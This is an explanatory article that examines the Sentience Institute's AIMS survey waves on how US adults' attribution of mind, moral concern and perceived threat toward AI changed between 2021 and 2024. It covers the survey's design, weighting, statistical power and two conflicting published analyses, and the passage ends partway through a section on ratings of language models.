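# How US public moral concern for sentient AI changed between 2021 and 2024, before and after ChatGPT

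## What the AIMS survey asked, whom and when

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey is a series of opinion polls of US adults that the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, has run since 2021. It covers how much of a mind people think artificial intelligence (AI) has, how they think humans should treat an AI that could suffer, and how dangerous they think AI is.

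Many philosophers hold that any being able to suffer has a claim to moral concern, and they have argued for decades about whether a machine could suffer. Polling on the subject is much newer. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) describe the AIMS results as the first nationally representative data on it. They compare a survey wave from late 2021 with one from spring 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the later wave, Americans attributed more mind to AI, felt more threatened by it and, on one of the measures, showed more moral concern for it. How reliable these increases are depends a good deal on how the researchers designed the survey.

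### The questions and their terms

Three waves, Main 2021, Main 2023 and Main 2024, used largely the same questionnaire, which had 86 questions in 2021. Respondents read short definitions at the start and again on each page where a term appeared. Sentience meant "the capacity to have positive and negative experiences, such as happiness and suffering". "Robots/AIs" meant "intelligent entities built by humans", with or without a body, whether they exist now or might exist later. This broad definition covers factory robots, problem-solving software and virtual copies of human brains.

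The survey left other terms undefined, including "welfare" and "moral circle" (roughly, the set of beings whose interests count morally). Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis wanted to spare respondents effort and avoid imposing meanings on them. In their report on the first wave, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey* (2022), they concede that some of the concern they recorded may come from people misunderstanding such words. Undefined terms also make it harder to compare waves. "Complex language algorithms" probably brought little to mind for most people in 2021, but by 2023 many would have thought of ChatGPT, so answers could change because people were picturing something different.

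Mind perception is how far people attribute mental capacities to something. Respondents used sliders from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much") to rate how far current robots and AIs have the capacity to experience emotions, have feelings, think analytically and be rational. Because respondents were rating *current* AI, the systems in question changed from year to year, and someone who gave a higher rating for analytical thinking in 2023 may have noticed that AI had improved.

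The researchers measured moral concern in two different ways. In one, respondents answered "How much moral concern do you think you should show" for each of 11 kinds of AI, on a scale from 1 ("less concern") to 5 ("more concern"). These ranged from machine-like cleaning robots and video game characters to human-like companion robots and exact digital copies of human brains. The question does not specify that any of them can feel anything.

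The other measure consists of statements that people agree or disagree with, most of which do specify sentience, such as "Sentient robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect" and "Torturing sentient robots/AIs is wrong". Some statements concern treatment, some concern protection from sadists and blackmailers, and a larger set concerns policy and activism, including welfare standards, legal rights and joining a public demonstration. Someone can agree with all of them and still believe that no AI will ever be sentient, so responses to these statements could change independently of the ratings of named kinds of AI.

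AIMS measures perceived threat with three statements: that robots/AIs "may be harmful" to "me personally", to "people in the USA" and to "future generations of people". These are easy to agree with, since almost any technology *may* be harmful. They also don't specify the type of harm, so someone worried about losing a job could give the same answers as someone worried about human extinction.

A fourth survey, Supplement 2023, had 111 questions and focused instead on AI risk, regulation and large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT (Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). It put the questions about risk and safety before those about the moral treatment of AI, and it asked about the mental capacities of language models instead of AI in general. It also dropped the word "sentient" from most of the moral statements it carried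 over, so that respondents judged whether "Robots/AIs deserve to be treated with respect". Because the Supplement followed Main 2023 almost immediately, a difference between their results is much better evidence about wording and question order than about change over time.

### The dates

The table lists the four surveys alongside the public events between them. The effective sample is the number of respondents used to judge precision after the researchers weighted the data, as explained below.

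| Date | Survey or event | Respondents | Effective sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2021 | Main 2021 | 1,232 | 942 |
| June 2022 | LaMDA affair: a Google engineer argues that the company's chatbot is sentient | | |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | | |
| March 2023 | Open letter calls for a six-month pause on advanced AI development | | |
| April–May 2023 | Main 2023 | 1,169 | 1,109 |
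| May–July 2023 | Supplement 2023 | 1,099 | 1,082 |
| November–December 2024 | Main 2024 | 1,099 | 1,023 |

The totals for Supplement 2023 and Main 2024 match by coincidence, which is less surprising because both had a target of about 1,100. The 2023 field dates are slightly uncertain because a Sentience Institute summary has Main 2023 running into June and the Supplement starting only then.

The first two main waves were about seventeen months apart, and "before and after ChatGPT" is a loose label for them because other AI events also fell in between. Early in 2022 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote on Twitter that large neural networks might be "slightly conscious". In June the engineer Blake Lemoine argued that Google's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and needed legal protection, which lost him his job and started a worldwide discussion. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion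 also arrived that year. ChatGPT followed, and the open letter, whose signatories included leading academics and executives, appeared only weeks before Main 2023 began.

These events relate to different parts of the questionnaire. The LaMDA affair was an argument about machine sentience, which is also the subject of the moral statements. ChatGPT gave millions of people direct experience of a fluent machine. The open letter was about danger, so it is at least as plausible an explanation as ChatGPT for any rise in perceived threat. Nobody collected AIMS data between December 2021 and April 2023, so it is impossible to separate the effects of these events using the main waves alone.

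There was also no wave before November 2021. If Americans had been growing steadily more wary of AI for years, their wariness would have risen between Main 2021 and Main 2023 even without ChatGPT. In their report on Main 2023, *Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) Survey*, Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis (2023) urge caution about trends drawn from two waves. Main 2024 helps with a narrower question. Because it came two years after ChatGPT's release, it can show whether a change recorded during the excitement of spring 2023 lasted.

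### The respondents

For all four surveys, the researchers recruited people through commercial online panels such as Ipsos iSay, Dynata and Disqo, whose members have signed up to answer questionnaires. The researchers balanced each sample to census figures for age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education and income, and recruited more than the target of 1,100 people when needed to achieve that balance.

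The AIMS reports call their quota samples "nationally representative", but these differ from random samples. In a random sample every adult has a known chance of selection, which is the basis for the usual margin of error (about three percentage points either way for 1,100 people). In a quota sample the company admits people from each group, such as women over 55, until it has enough, so the sample depends on who joined a panel and chose to answer that week. The quotas control the mix of six traits but not other characteristics, such as interest in technology. The three-point margin therefore covers only sampling noise, and the true uncertainty is larger by an unknown amount. Recruitment can matter a great deal on this subject. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes Compared to a Nationally Representative* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) found that in late 2024 a parallel sample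 from Prolific, another recruitment platform, differed significantly from the Main 2024 panels on 82% of items.

This bias affects comparisons over time less than it affects single figures. If panel members are always somewhat keener on technology than the public, the bias appears in both waves and largely cancels out of the difference between them. It does not cancel if the kind of person who joins a panel changed between the waves.

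Quotas never come out exactly right, so the researchers corrected the remainder with weights, using a procedure called raking. Women made up 54% of the Main 2021 sample against 52% in the census figures. For gender alone the correction would be:

- Each woman's answers count 52/54 = 0.96 times.
- Each man's answers count 48/46 = 1.04 times.

The program then does the same for age, which slightly upsets the gender balance. It adjusts for the other traits in turn and repeats the cycle until all of them match at the same time.

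Weighting makes results less precise because they depend more on a few heavily weighted people. The design effect measures this loss, and dividing the sample size by it gives the effective sample size. Main 2021 had a design effect of 1.308, which reduces its 1,232 respondents to an effective 942. The other three surveys had design effects between 1.02 and 1.07. Main 2021, the baseline for every comparison, is therefore the least precise wave, though it has the most respondents.

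The census targets also changed between waves, by more than the population did. Anthis and colleagues list people aged 55 and over as 45% of US adults for Main 2021 and 39% for the 2023 surveys. The white share falls from 71% to 61%, at least partly because the categories changed. The shares for race and ethnicity add up to 107% in the first list, which suggests that it counts many Hispanic people twice, and to 101% in the second. The change in the age target matters more because, if the weights followed these lists, Main 2021 describes an older public than Main 2023 does. If people aged 55 and over rated AI ten points lower than everyone else on a 0–100 slider, cutting their share by six points would raise the national average by 0.6 points without anyone changing their mind. That effect is small, but some of the reported changes are small too.

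Each questionnaire included an attention check midway through, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed it. In the Supplement, the check was a sentence about the history of robots that ended "If you read this, respond with 'Agree' for this item". The researchers also barred people who had taken one survey from taking the next.

Because of this second rule, AIMS is a repeated cross-section: each wave puts the questions to new people. Anthis and colleagues call the study "longitudinal", a word that many researchers reserve for designs that return to the same individuals. Using new people prevents an earlier interview from influencing later answers, since answering dozens of questions about the suffering of robots may change how someone thinks about the matter. But it also means that AIMS shows only net change. If a tenth of the public became convinced that AI has feelings while another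 tenth gave up the same belief, the averages would not change. The data also cannot show whether the people who took up ChatGPT are the ones whose views changed.

### Scales and indices

Respondents answered each statement on a six-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with a separate "No opinion" option at the end. Pauketat and colleagues report that in Main 2021, "No opinion" averaged 17% on the six statements about the treatment of AI and 11% on the threat statements. It was 4% on comparable statements about animals.

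The researchers handle "No opinion" answers in two ways. They exclude them from agreement percentages, which give the share choosing "somewhat agree", "agree" or "strongly agree" among people who gave an opinion. For an index, which averages several related items, they score answers from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree") and count "No opinion" as 4, the midpoint. They reason that dropping people would waste data and could bias the result if those without opinions differ from the rest. The weakness is that this treats a person who has never thought about sentient robots the same as one who has considered the matter and is exactly neutral.

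In Main 2021, 74.91% of respondents who gave an opinion agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect. If 17% of all respondents chose "No opinion", the group's average, then about 62% agreed and 21% disagreed. The treatment of "No opinion" also changes the index score. Assuming for simplicity that everyone who agreed chose plain "agree" (6) and everyone who disagreed chose plain "disagree" (2), the average is 4.82 with "No opinion" counted at the midpoint and 4.99 with those respondents excluded.

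Suppose a year of heavy news coverage of AI then leads ten of the 17 undecided people to form a view, five on each side, while nobody else changes their mind.

| Out of 100 respondents | First wave | Later wave |
|---|---|---|
| Agree | 62 | 67 |
| Disagree | 21 | 26 |
| No opinion | 17 | 7 |
| Reported percent agree | 74.7% | 72.0% |
| Average on the 1–7 scale | 4.82 | 4.82 |

In this invented example, the published percentage falls by almost three points and the average stays the same, while the number of people who agree rises. All three correctly describe the same answers. The measures would diverge like this in a period when many people first formed an opinion about AI. Anthis and colleagues run their significance tests on averages, because an average uses more of the information in each answer, so a percentage and the test beside it do not measure quite the same thing.

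The index of concern for named kinds of AI averages the 11 ratings from 1 to 5, and the mind perception index averages the four sliders. Neither involves "No opinion" answers. Perceived threat averages its three statements on the 1–7 scale, so it does depend on the midpoint rule. In the mind perception index, feeling and thinking count equally because each has two sliders. A respondent who gives AI 90 for each thinking item and 0 for each feeling item scores 45, the same as someone who puts every slider at 45. The first respondent regards AI as a clever tool, while the second half-believes that it feels. Only the separate items show this difference, which matters a good deal for moral concern.

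## How large a change two survey waves can detect

The percentages and averages in the AIMS reports come from samples, so two waves would differ a little even if nobody had changed their mind. For example, support for a global ban on developing sentience in AI was 57.7% in Main 2021 and 61.5% in Main 2023. That 3.8-point rise could reflect a change in public opinion or only chance differences in who answered. The same is true of every rise between the two waves, and a short calculation shows how large a gap has to be before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

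### How much two samples differ by luck

The standard error is roughly how far a sample's figure tends to fall from the figure one would get by asking everybody. For the share p of respondents who give a particular answer, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of respondents. It is largest when p is one half, when it equals 1.42 percentage points for Main 2021 (1,232 respondents) and 1.46 for Main 2023 (1,169 respondents).

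A comparison between waves contains the errors of both. Because the samples are independent, the errors sometimes add up and sometimes partly cancel, and the standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(1.42² + 1.46²) = 2.04 points

If opinion had not changed, the gap between two such samples would exceed 1.96 standard errors, or 4.0 points here, one time in 20. Researchers conventionally call a larger gap statistically significant. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed, so a gap of 4.0 points has a p-value of 0.05.

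If public opinion had moved by four points, the gap between the samples would fall below the four points needed for significance about half the time, and the researchers would miss the change. Survey planners usually want an 80% chance of detection, which requires a true change of 2.8 standard errors, or 5.7 points. A true change of three points would reach significance 31% of the time, and one of two points about one time in six.

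Using the effective sample sizes raises the thresholds. They are higher still for agree–disagree statements, because the percentages leave out "No opinion" answers. The table below assumes that 17% chose "No opinion" in both waves, the share who did so on the treatment statements in 2021. It also shows thresholds for two other kinds of answer, based on Anthis and colleagues' published standard errors. For the concern ratings, it assumes that Main 2021 was about as precise as Main 2023.

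| Measure | Standard error of the gap | Gap at the edge of significance | True change found 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage near 50%, all respondents | 2.0 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| Percentage near 50%, effective samples | 2.2 | 4.3 | 6.2 |
| The same, without "No opinion" answers | 2.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| 0–100 slider ("having feelings") | 1.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| 1–5 rating of moral concern | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.14 |

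Low power also means that significant results close to the threshold are likely to overstate how far public opinion moved, even when the direction is right. If the true change is two points, for example, the measured change will be significant only when sampling error raises it to four or more, at least double the true change.

### Correcting for many comparisons

The researchers compared dozens of answers across the two waves. At the usual cutoff, each comparison has a one in 20 chance of a false alarm, so 93 comparisons would produce between four and five "significant" changes on average even if opinion had not changed. The false discovery rate correction limits the share of false alarms among the results called significant. At a rate of 0.1, no more than about one in ten of those results should be false on average.

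The standard version, named Benjamini–Hochberg after the statisticians who devised it, works like this:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest and number them, so that the smallest has rank 1.
2. Multiply each p-value by the number of tests and divide by its rank.
3. Wherever a result further down the list has a smaller product, use that smaller number instead. This keeps a stronger result from ending up with a worse adjusted value than a weaker one.
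4. Call a result significant if its adjusted value is no higher than the chosen rate.

Here is an invented case with five tests.

| Rank | p-value | p × 5 ÷ rank | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 0.067 | 0.058 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 5 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

Two results remain significant at a false discovery rate of 0.05, and four at a rate of 0.1. Whether a result remains significant also depends on the other results. A p-value of 0.046 is more likely to pass when many of the other p-values are small than when almost nothing changed.

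Support for a proposed ban on sentient AI rose from 57.7% to 61.5%. Anthis and colleagues give this rise a p-value of 0.046, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but after correction the value was 0.1005, just above their cutoff of 0.1. It was the only change with a p-value below 0.05 that was no longer significant after correction. They still list increased support for banning sentience-related technologies among their main findings in the discussion section.

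Calculating the p-value from the two percentages gives about 0.06, or 0.08 with the effective samples, which is not significant even before correction. The researchers' p-value is lower because they tested average answers, which is a more sensitive test. Neither p-value is a reason to think that support stayed level, since a true rise of four points would give a non-significant result about half the time.

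A third wave was much better evidence than any adjustment to the first two. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports 66% support for the ban in Main 2024, about eight points above 2021. That difference is nearly four standard errors, even on the effective samples. Support for the ban therefore rose between 2021 and 2024, although the comparison of 2021 with 2023 could not establish it.

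### Two analyses of the same answers

The team has published two conflicting accounts of what changed between Main 2021 and Main 2023. In their September 2023 report, Pauketat and colleagues compared 93 items and indices, found nine statistically significant changes and described public opinion as "largely consistent" with 2021. The later paper by Anthis and colleagues, which has the same lead researchers, reports significant increases in mind perception, moral concern and perceived threat. Its text mentions 22 changes that remained significant after correction.

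| What the researchers compared | Pauketat and colleagues, September 2023 | Anthis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mental capacities of current AI | Index rose, and "thinking analytically" in particular | All four capacities rose |
| Concern for named kinds of AI | Animal-like companion robots only | Index and ten of the 11 kinds rose |
| Perceived threat | Rose | All three statements rose |
| Likelihood of sentient AI within 100 years | Rose | Rose |
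| Years until AI is sentient | Shorter, not significant | Shorter, p < 0.001 |
| Ban on sentient AI | Higher, not significant | Higher, failed the correction |

The September report also shows a significant rise in exposure to stories and news about AI. The changes it reports total nine if perceived threat counts as four (the index and its three statements) and mind perception as two.

The two analyses differ most on moral concern for named kinds of AI. Using the same respondents' answers to the same questions, one found a significant rise for ten kinds of AI and the other found one for a single kind. The raw ratings mostly went up in both analyses, but the analyses differ on whether chance could explain the increases.

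The Sentience Institute's *Americans More Alarmed about AI since ChatGPT*, an undated press release, had already used the bolder description. It announces significant increases in moral concern, mind perception, perceived threat and support for banning sentience-related technologies, but links to the report on Main 2023, which is far more cautious. The release may be drawing on indices, since the sentence before the one announcing the increases is about "multi-item measures". An index can show a significant change when its separate items don't, because averaging several answers removes some of the noise. That could reconcile the two accounts of the ban, which is one of three proposed bans on such technologies in the main survey. It doesn't explain the disagreement about concern for named kinds of AI, which extends to the individual ratings.

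A looser cutoff seems to explain why Anthis and colleagues found more significant results than Pauketat and colleagues. Anthis and colleagues required a p-value below 0.05 and a false discovery rate of 0.1. Pauketat and colleagues counted a change as significant only if it remained so after correcting for the false discovery rate, but they don't state the rate they used. If it was the more common 0.05, they would have had fewer significant results.

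The length of the list could matter too. The ban's adjusted value is 2.18 times its p-value, which under the standard procedure puts it about 46% of the way down the list. If it came directly after the 22 changes in the text, the list had about 50 comparisons. If the list had 93, roughly 42 other changes must have had smaller p-values. The shorter list looks more plausible, and it would make the correction more lenient if the comparisons left off it mostly showed little change. This is an inference from two published numbers, and the list would be longer if the text omits some significant changes.

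However, neither explanation is enough. Anthis and colleagues give p-values below 0.001 for 11 changes, including those for emotions, feelings and the index of concern for named kinds of AI. With 11 such values on a list of 93, each would have an adjusted value below 0.01, so all 11 changes would have stayed significant on the September list at any commonly used cutoff. The September report doesn't include all of them, so the p-values themselves must have differed, which suggests a difference in the tests or in how the researchers prepared the data.

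For the mind, concern and threat items, Anthis and colleagues describe a generalized linear regression of the average response on time. With only two waves, the regression line connects two averages, so testing whether the line slopes is the same as testing whether the averages differ. The regression should give nearly the same answer as the calculation at the start of this section.

The choice of test could easily change the result for forecasts of when AI will become sentient, because some respondents enter enormous numbers of years. A few such answers can distort the average and hide a real shift among everyone else. In their report on the first wave, Pauketat and colleagues attribute the very large coefficients in their regressions on this question to these answers. A test based on the ranking of answers avoids the problem, and the researchers used one, the Mann–Whitney test, for these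 forecasts in their 2026 comparison of recruitment platforms.

This item also had the only wording change between the main waves. In 2021, people had to enter 0 if they thought AI would never be sentient and −1 if they thought it already was. In 2023 the researchers swapped the codes. Someone who thinks AI is sentient now might naturally enter 0, meaning zero years away. Anyone who did this in 2021 without reading the instructions closely was recorded as "never", but the same answer was recorded correctly in 2023. Some of the reported shift from "never" to "already" could therefore come from the answer codes, and a smaller p-value would not make that explanation less likely.

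Preregistration, in which researchers publish their plans before collecting data, limits this kind of flexibility only for the analyses the plan covers. The team preregistered all its waves. For 82 of the 86 questions in 2021, four researchers recorded ranges that they were 80% confident would contain the results. These ranges predicted the level of each answer in 2021, so they don't determine how to compare it with a later wave.

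Anthis and colleagues posted the first version of the paper in July 2024, and it already had these p-values. The version they published in 2025 at CHI, a leading conference on human–computer interaction, has a new title but the same test, cutoffs and p-values. Whatever produced the larger count therefore happened before they posted the first version.

### Recomputing the changes in mind perception

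For the four mental capacities, Anthis and colleagues report the average and standard error in both waves, so the results can be checked independently. Dividing the gap between waves by its standard error gives a z-score, the number of standard errors between the two averages. For "thinking analytically", the standard errors of 0.780 and 0.766 combine to 1.09, so the 4.4-point gap has a z-score of 4.0. The p-values in the "recomputed" column below come from these published figures, not the raw data.

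| Capacity | 2021 | 2023 | Gap | z | Recomputed p | Printed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking analytically | 62.7 | 67.1 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 0.00006 | < 0.001 |
| Being rational | 51.4 | 53.8 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.042 | 0.012 |
| Experiencing emotions | 34.3 | 36.8 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 0.048 | < 0.001 |
| Having feelings | 33.7 | 36.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.027 | < 0.001 |

The rise in analytical thinking is well supported. The other three changes are close to the threshold for significance, and their printed p-values are much smaller than the averages and standard errors imply. Rounding can't explain the difference. The averages for emotions are printed as 34.3 and 36.8, so the unrounded gap is at most 2.6 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.04. A p-value below 0.001 would require a gap of about 4.2 points or a standard error 40% smaller.

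The paper's description of the test doesn't explain the discrepancy. The researchers may have tested unweighted answers but reported weighted averages, adjusted the regression for respondents' traits without mentioning it, or made a copying error. The raw data and R code are public on the Open Science Framework, so anyone could rerun the analysis to find out. Until someone does, the recomputed values are safer to use because readers can reproduce them from the printed figures.

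They may even be generous. Multiplying a standard error by the square root of the sample size recovers the spread of the answers. With the full sample sizes, the spread for "being rational" is 29.0 points in both waves, to within rounding. With the effective sizes it would be 25.3 in 2021 and 28.2 in 2023, and two of the other three capacities show a similar jump. It's more likely that the spread stayed the same and that the printed standard errors leave out the precision lost through weighting. Putting that loss back gives these p-values:

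- thinking analytically: 0.0002
- having feelings: 0.04
- being rational: 0.06
- experiencing emotions: 0.07

These results fit the September report much better than the later paper. Even if the rise in analytical thinking were the only real change among the 93, its adjusted p-value would be about 0.02. If nine results had smaller p-values than "having feelings", its recomputed p-value of 0.027 would be adjusted to about 0.25. A team that corrected p-values like these would single out analytical thinking, as Pauketat and colleagues did.

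Beliefs about AI's feelings appear to have risen slightly, by an estimated amount between two and three points on a 100-point scale, though no change is still a real possibility. Two waves of this size would miss a true change of 2.5 points about half the time, so the results don't show that these beliefs stayed the same. The ratings for emotions and feelings both rose, but they are so similar that they hardly count as separate evidence.

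The rise in perceived threat passes a similar check. Agreement that AI may harm "me personally" rose from 50.7% to 58.7%, "people in the USA" from 64.5% to 70.4%, and "future generations of people" from 69.2% to 74.7%. Even with the effective samples, and without the 11% of respondents in each wave who had no opinion, the p-values are about 0.0006, 0.007 and 0.009. The published p-values are all below 0.001, which is plausible because the researchers tested average answers, not percentages. All three increases exceed the 4.8 points required by the strictest percentage row in the first table, and the rise is significant in both of the team's analyses.

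## The mind people attribute to AI

Respondents rated current AI on four mental capacities. Psychologists often class two of these, thinking analytically and being rational, as agency, and the other two, emotions and feelings, as experience. The terms follow Heather Gray, Kurt Gray and Daniel Wegner's *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (2007), in which people compared 13 characters two at a time, including a baby, a frog, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. For each pair, they judged which character had more of a given capacity, such as feeling pain or planning ahead. The judgments about 18 capacities largely reduced to two scores for each character, one for experience and one for agency. Experience included hunger, fear, pleasure and consciousness, and agency included self-control, memory, planning and thought. Kismet had a middling score on agency and almost none on experience.

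People were also more reluctant to harm characters that scored high on experience, and they thought characters that scored high on agency deserved more punishment for doing wrong. If the same holds for AI, a public that thinks AI has become cleverer would not necessarily care more about its welfare. Moral concern would more likely come from believing that AI has feelings.

Psychologists still disagree about how many dimensions people use. Anthis and colleagues describe rival schemes with one, three and five. Two are enough to sort most of the AIMS questions about AI's mind:

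| What respondents judged | Dimension | Change from 2021 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI: thinking analytically | Agency | +4.4 points out of 100 |
| Current AI: being rational | Agency | +2.4 points |
| Current AI: experiencing emotions | Experience | +2.5 points |
| Current AI: having feelings | Experience | +2.8 points |
| The average AI: intentions | Agency | No significant change |
| The average computer: a mind of its own | Agency | No significant change |
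| The average robot: consciousness | Experience | No significant change |
| The average digital simulation: emotions | Experience | No significant change |
| Whether any existing AI is sentient | Experience | +0.7 points in the share answering yes |

Some of these placements are approximate. "A mind of its own" could mean a will or an inner life, and consciousness counts as experience here mainly because it did for the people Gray and her colleagues surveyed.

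### Thinking and feeling before and after ChatGPT

Americans already attributed a fair amount of mind to AI before ChatGPT. In Main 2021, the two agency sliders averaged 57 out of 100 and the two experience sliders averaged 34. Anthis and colleagues report that mind perception was higher than they had predicted. In Main 2023, the averages were a little over 60 for agency and a little under 37 for experience. The gap was 23 points in the first wave and 24 in the second, so people still attributed much more thinking than feeling to AI.

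An average of 34 doesn't mean that a third of the public believes AI has feelings. Individual answers were widely scattered, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average) of about 30 points on each slider. The changes between waves look small against that. If you picked one person at random from each wave, the 2023 respondent would give the higher rating for analytical thinking about 55% of the time, and the higher rating for feelings about 53% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. (This assumes that the answers follow a bell curve, which is only approximately true.)

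The best supported of the four increases is in analytical thinking, the capacity for which ChatGPT gave the most visible evidence. People could watch it summarise a document or work through a problem, but nothing it did could show whether it felt anything.

Ratings for emotions and feelings rose along with those for thinking. Analytical thinking accounts for a little over a third of the rise in the mind perception index, while emotions and feelings together account for 44%. The two waves are too small to show that analytical thinking rose by more than feelings did. The difference between the two increases is about 1.5 points, with a standard error of around 1.7 if a person's two answers are unrelated. The standard error is somewhat smaller if people who rate AI highly on one capacity tend to do so on the other, but probably not by enough to change this conclusion.

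### Questions on which opinion hardly changed

The four questions about the average robot, computer, AI and digital simulation measure anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to nonhuman things. Pauketat and colleagues wrote them by shortening a 2010 questionnaire from Adam Waytz and colleagues and adapting it to technology. Anthis and colleagues found no significant change in the answers to any of the four between 2021 and 2023.

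Answers to these questions could stay level even if opinions about AI had changed. Waytz's questionnaire measures a personal trait, which shouldn't change much with the news. Only one of the four questions mentions AI. The word "average" also matters, because someone impressed by ChatGPT could rate current AI more highly as a whole and still think the average computer is as mindless as ever.

The Sentience Institute's press release said that "people increasingly view AIs as having minds of their own". The survey gives less support to this strong version of the finding. The question closest to that phrase, about the average computer, showed no significant change, and neither did the question about the average AI's intentions. A person can think that software analyses things well without thinking that it has intentions.

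Belief that sentient AI already exists hardly changed either. Asked to answer yes, no or not sure, 18.1% of respondents said yes in 2021 and 18.8% in 2023. The LaMDA affair, which came between these two waves, had no visible effect on the total. In Main 2024, Pauketat and colleagues report unweighted figures of 17% yes, 45% no and 38% not sure.

The Sentience Institute publicised a figure of 20% for 2023. That figure probably comes from the Supplement, because the same sentence of the press release gives 69% support for a ban on sentient AI, well above the 61.5% in Main 2023. Pauketat and colleagues describe the Supplement's result as about the same as in 2021.

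The share answering yes rose 0.7 points between the first two waves, with a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so the true change could be anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about four. That rules out a large increase in belief but is compatible with the slider results. Even if the 2.8-point rise in the average rating for "having feelings" came entirely from people who jumped from 0 to 100, the share answering yes would have risen by only about 2.8 points, which these samples could easily miss. If many people instead went from 20 to 25, hardly any of them would have switched from "no" to "yes". The yes-or-no question therefore cannot confirm or refute a small shift in the ratings.

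The share of "yes" answers may also have a floor, because some respondents say yes to almost anything. Pauketat and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been inclined to agree in a survey devoted to sentient AI, which probably implied that such AI was possible. If this habit produces a steady few percent of the "yes" answers in every wave, the total would look more stable than people's considered beliefs are.

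Opinion on whether AI could ever be sentient was even steadier. In 2021, 35% said yes, 24% said no and 42% were not sure. In 2024, the unweighted figures were 35%, 25% and 40%. In both years, about half the people who said yes believed that sentient AI already existed, assuming that everyone who believed this also said yes.

### The odds of sentient AI within a century

Respondents' average estimate of the chance that AI will be sentient within the next 100 years rose from about 60% in 2021 to 64% in 2023, a significant increase in both of the team's analyses. This is compatible with the steady beliefs about existing AI, since someone who watches AI improve quickly could think sentience more likely in the coming century while remaining sure that no AI is sentient yet. Respondents in 2023 also forecast fewer years until AI becomes sentient, though the change in answer codes makes that result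 harder to interpret.

The 60% is odd given the answers about whether sentient AI is possible. Suppose that in 2021 everyone who thought it possible was certain it would arrive by about 2120, and everyone who thought it impossible gave it no chance. The "not sure" group would then have to average 61% to produce the overall figure. If the first group was less certain, the "not sure" average would have to be higher still, unless people who had called sentient AI impossible gave it a fair chance of happening. Either way, many respondents who had not said that sentient AI was possible still put the odds of it happening by about 2120 at better than even.

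Pauketat and colleagues infer from this that the form of the question affects the answer, with a forced choice between yes, no and not sure bringing out more doubt than a scale does. Question order may also contribute, because the forecasts came after the sections on moral treatment and social relations, when respondents had already answered dozens of questions about sentient robots. The 60% is therefore hard to take at face value. The four-point rise is less affected, because respondents in 2023 went through the same sections in the same order.

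### The fall in the index by late 2024

The index that averages the four sliders was 45.5 in 2021 and 48.6 in 2023. Pauketat and colleagues report 45.6 for Main 2024, almost the same as in 2021, which suggests that the increase had disappeared. However, the first two averages are weighted and the third is not, so they are not fully comparable.

Weighting changes an average only if people with heavier weights answer differently from people with lighter ones, and it probably made little difference here. The gap between Main 2024 and the parallel Prolific sample on this index is 5.0 points with or without weights. The weights in Main 2024 also varied very little (design effect 1.07). Going by the published comparison with Prolific, the index has a standard deviation of about 22.5 points. Weighting could therefore raise the average from 45.6 to 48.6 only if the correlation between respondents'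 weights and ratings were nearly 0.5. The weights reflect only the six census traits, which are unlikely to produce a correlation above 0.15, and a correlation of that size would change the average by less than a point.

The index had very probably returned to about its 2021 level by late 2024. The rise and the fall were each about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain either. Over the whole period, the figures are compatible with a net change of up to two points in either direction.

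The rise and fall in the index are less convincing as two separate findings because both comparisons use the same 2023 sample. If the panels happened to supply more people keen on AI that spring, the index would rise and then fall even if the public's views had not changed. The Prolific comparison shows that recruitment can have an effect of this size. In the same weeks of 2024, with the same questionnaire, the Prolific sample averaged 40.6, a five-point difference from the panel sample that is larger than either change between waves.

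The Prolific responses also suggest that familiarity with AI does not necessarily lead people to see more mind in it. Of the Prolific respondents, 64% said they had had a conversation with a robot or AI, against 29% of Main 2024. More of them thought sentient AI was possible (41% against 35%), but fewer thought it already existed (11% against 17%). Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the samples could be due to differences in background. People who had more contact with AI, in person or through stories and news, tended to attribute more mind to it, so the Prolific respondents' greater exposure should have put them about 1.4 points above the main panels. Unmeasured traits, such as whatever draws people to a research platform, must have outweighed this effect.

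If the rise and fall were real, the excitement of spring 2023 may have raised ratings temporarily, until chatbots became ordinary. Alternatively, people's standards may have risen. Someone who had used a chatbot for two years might expect more from a machine before calling it analytical, so ratings could stay level or fall while the technology improved.

Ratings of individual capacities could also have moved in opposite directions without the average showing it. If analytical thinking had kept its 2023 rating of 67.1, the other three capacities would have averaged 38.5 in 2024, down from 42.4 in 2023 and a little below the 39.8 of 2021. In that case, the public would have come to see AI as clever but unfeeling, rather than losing enthusiasm for it in general, though the index would be the same.

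### Language models and ChatGPT

In Supplement 2023, people rated "current large language models (i.e., those that exist in 2023, like ChatGPT)" instead of robots/AIs in general, using the same four sliders and ten new ones. Anthis and colleagues found that people rated language models lower than robots/AIs on all four shared capacities, including analytical thinking.

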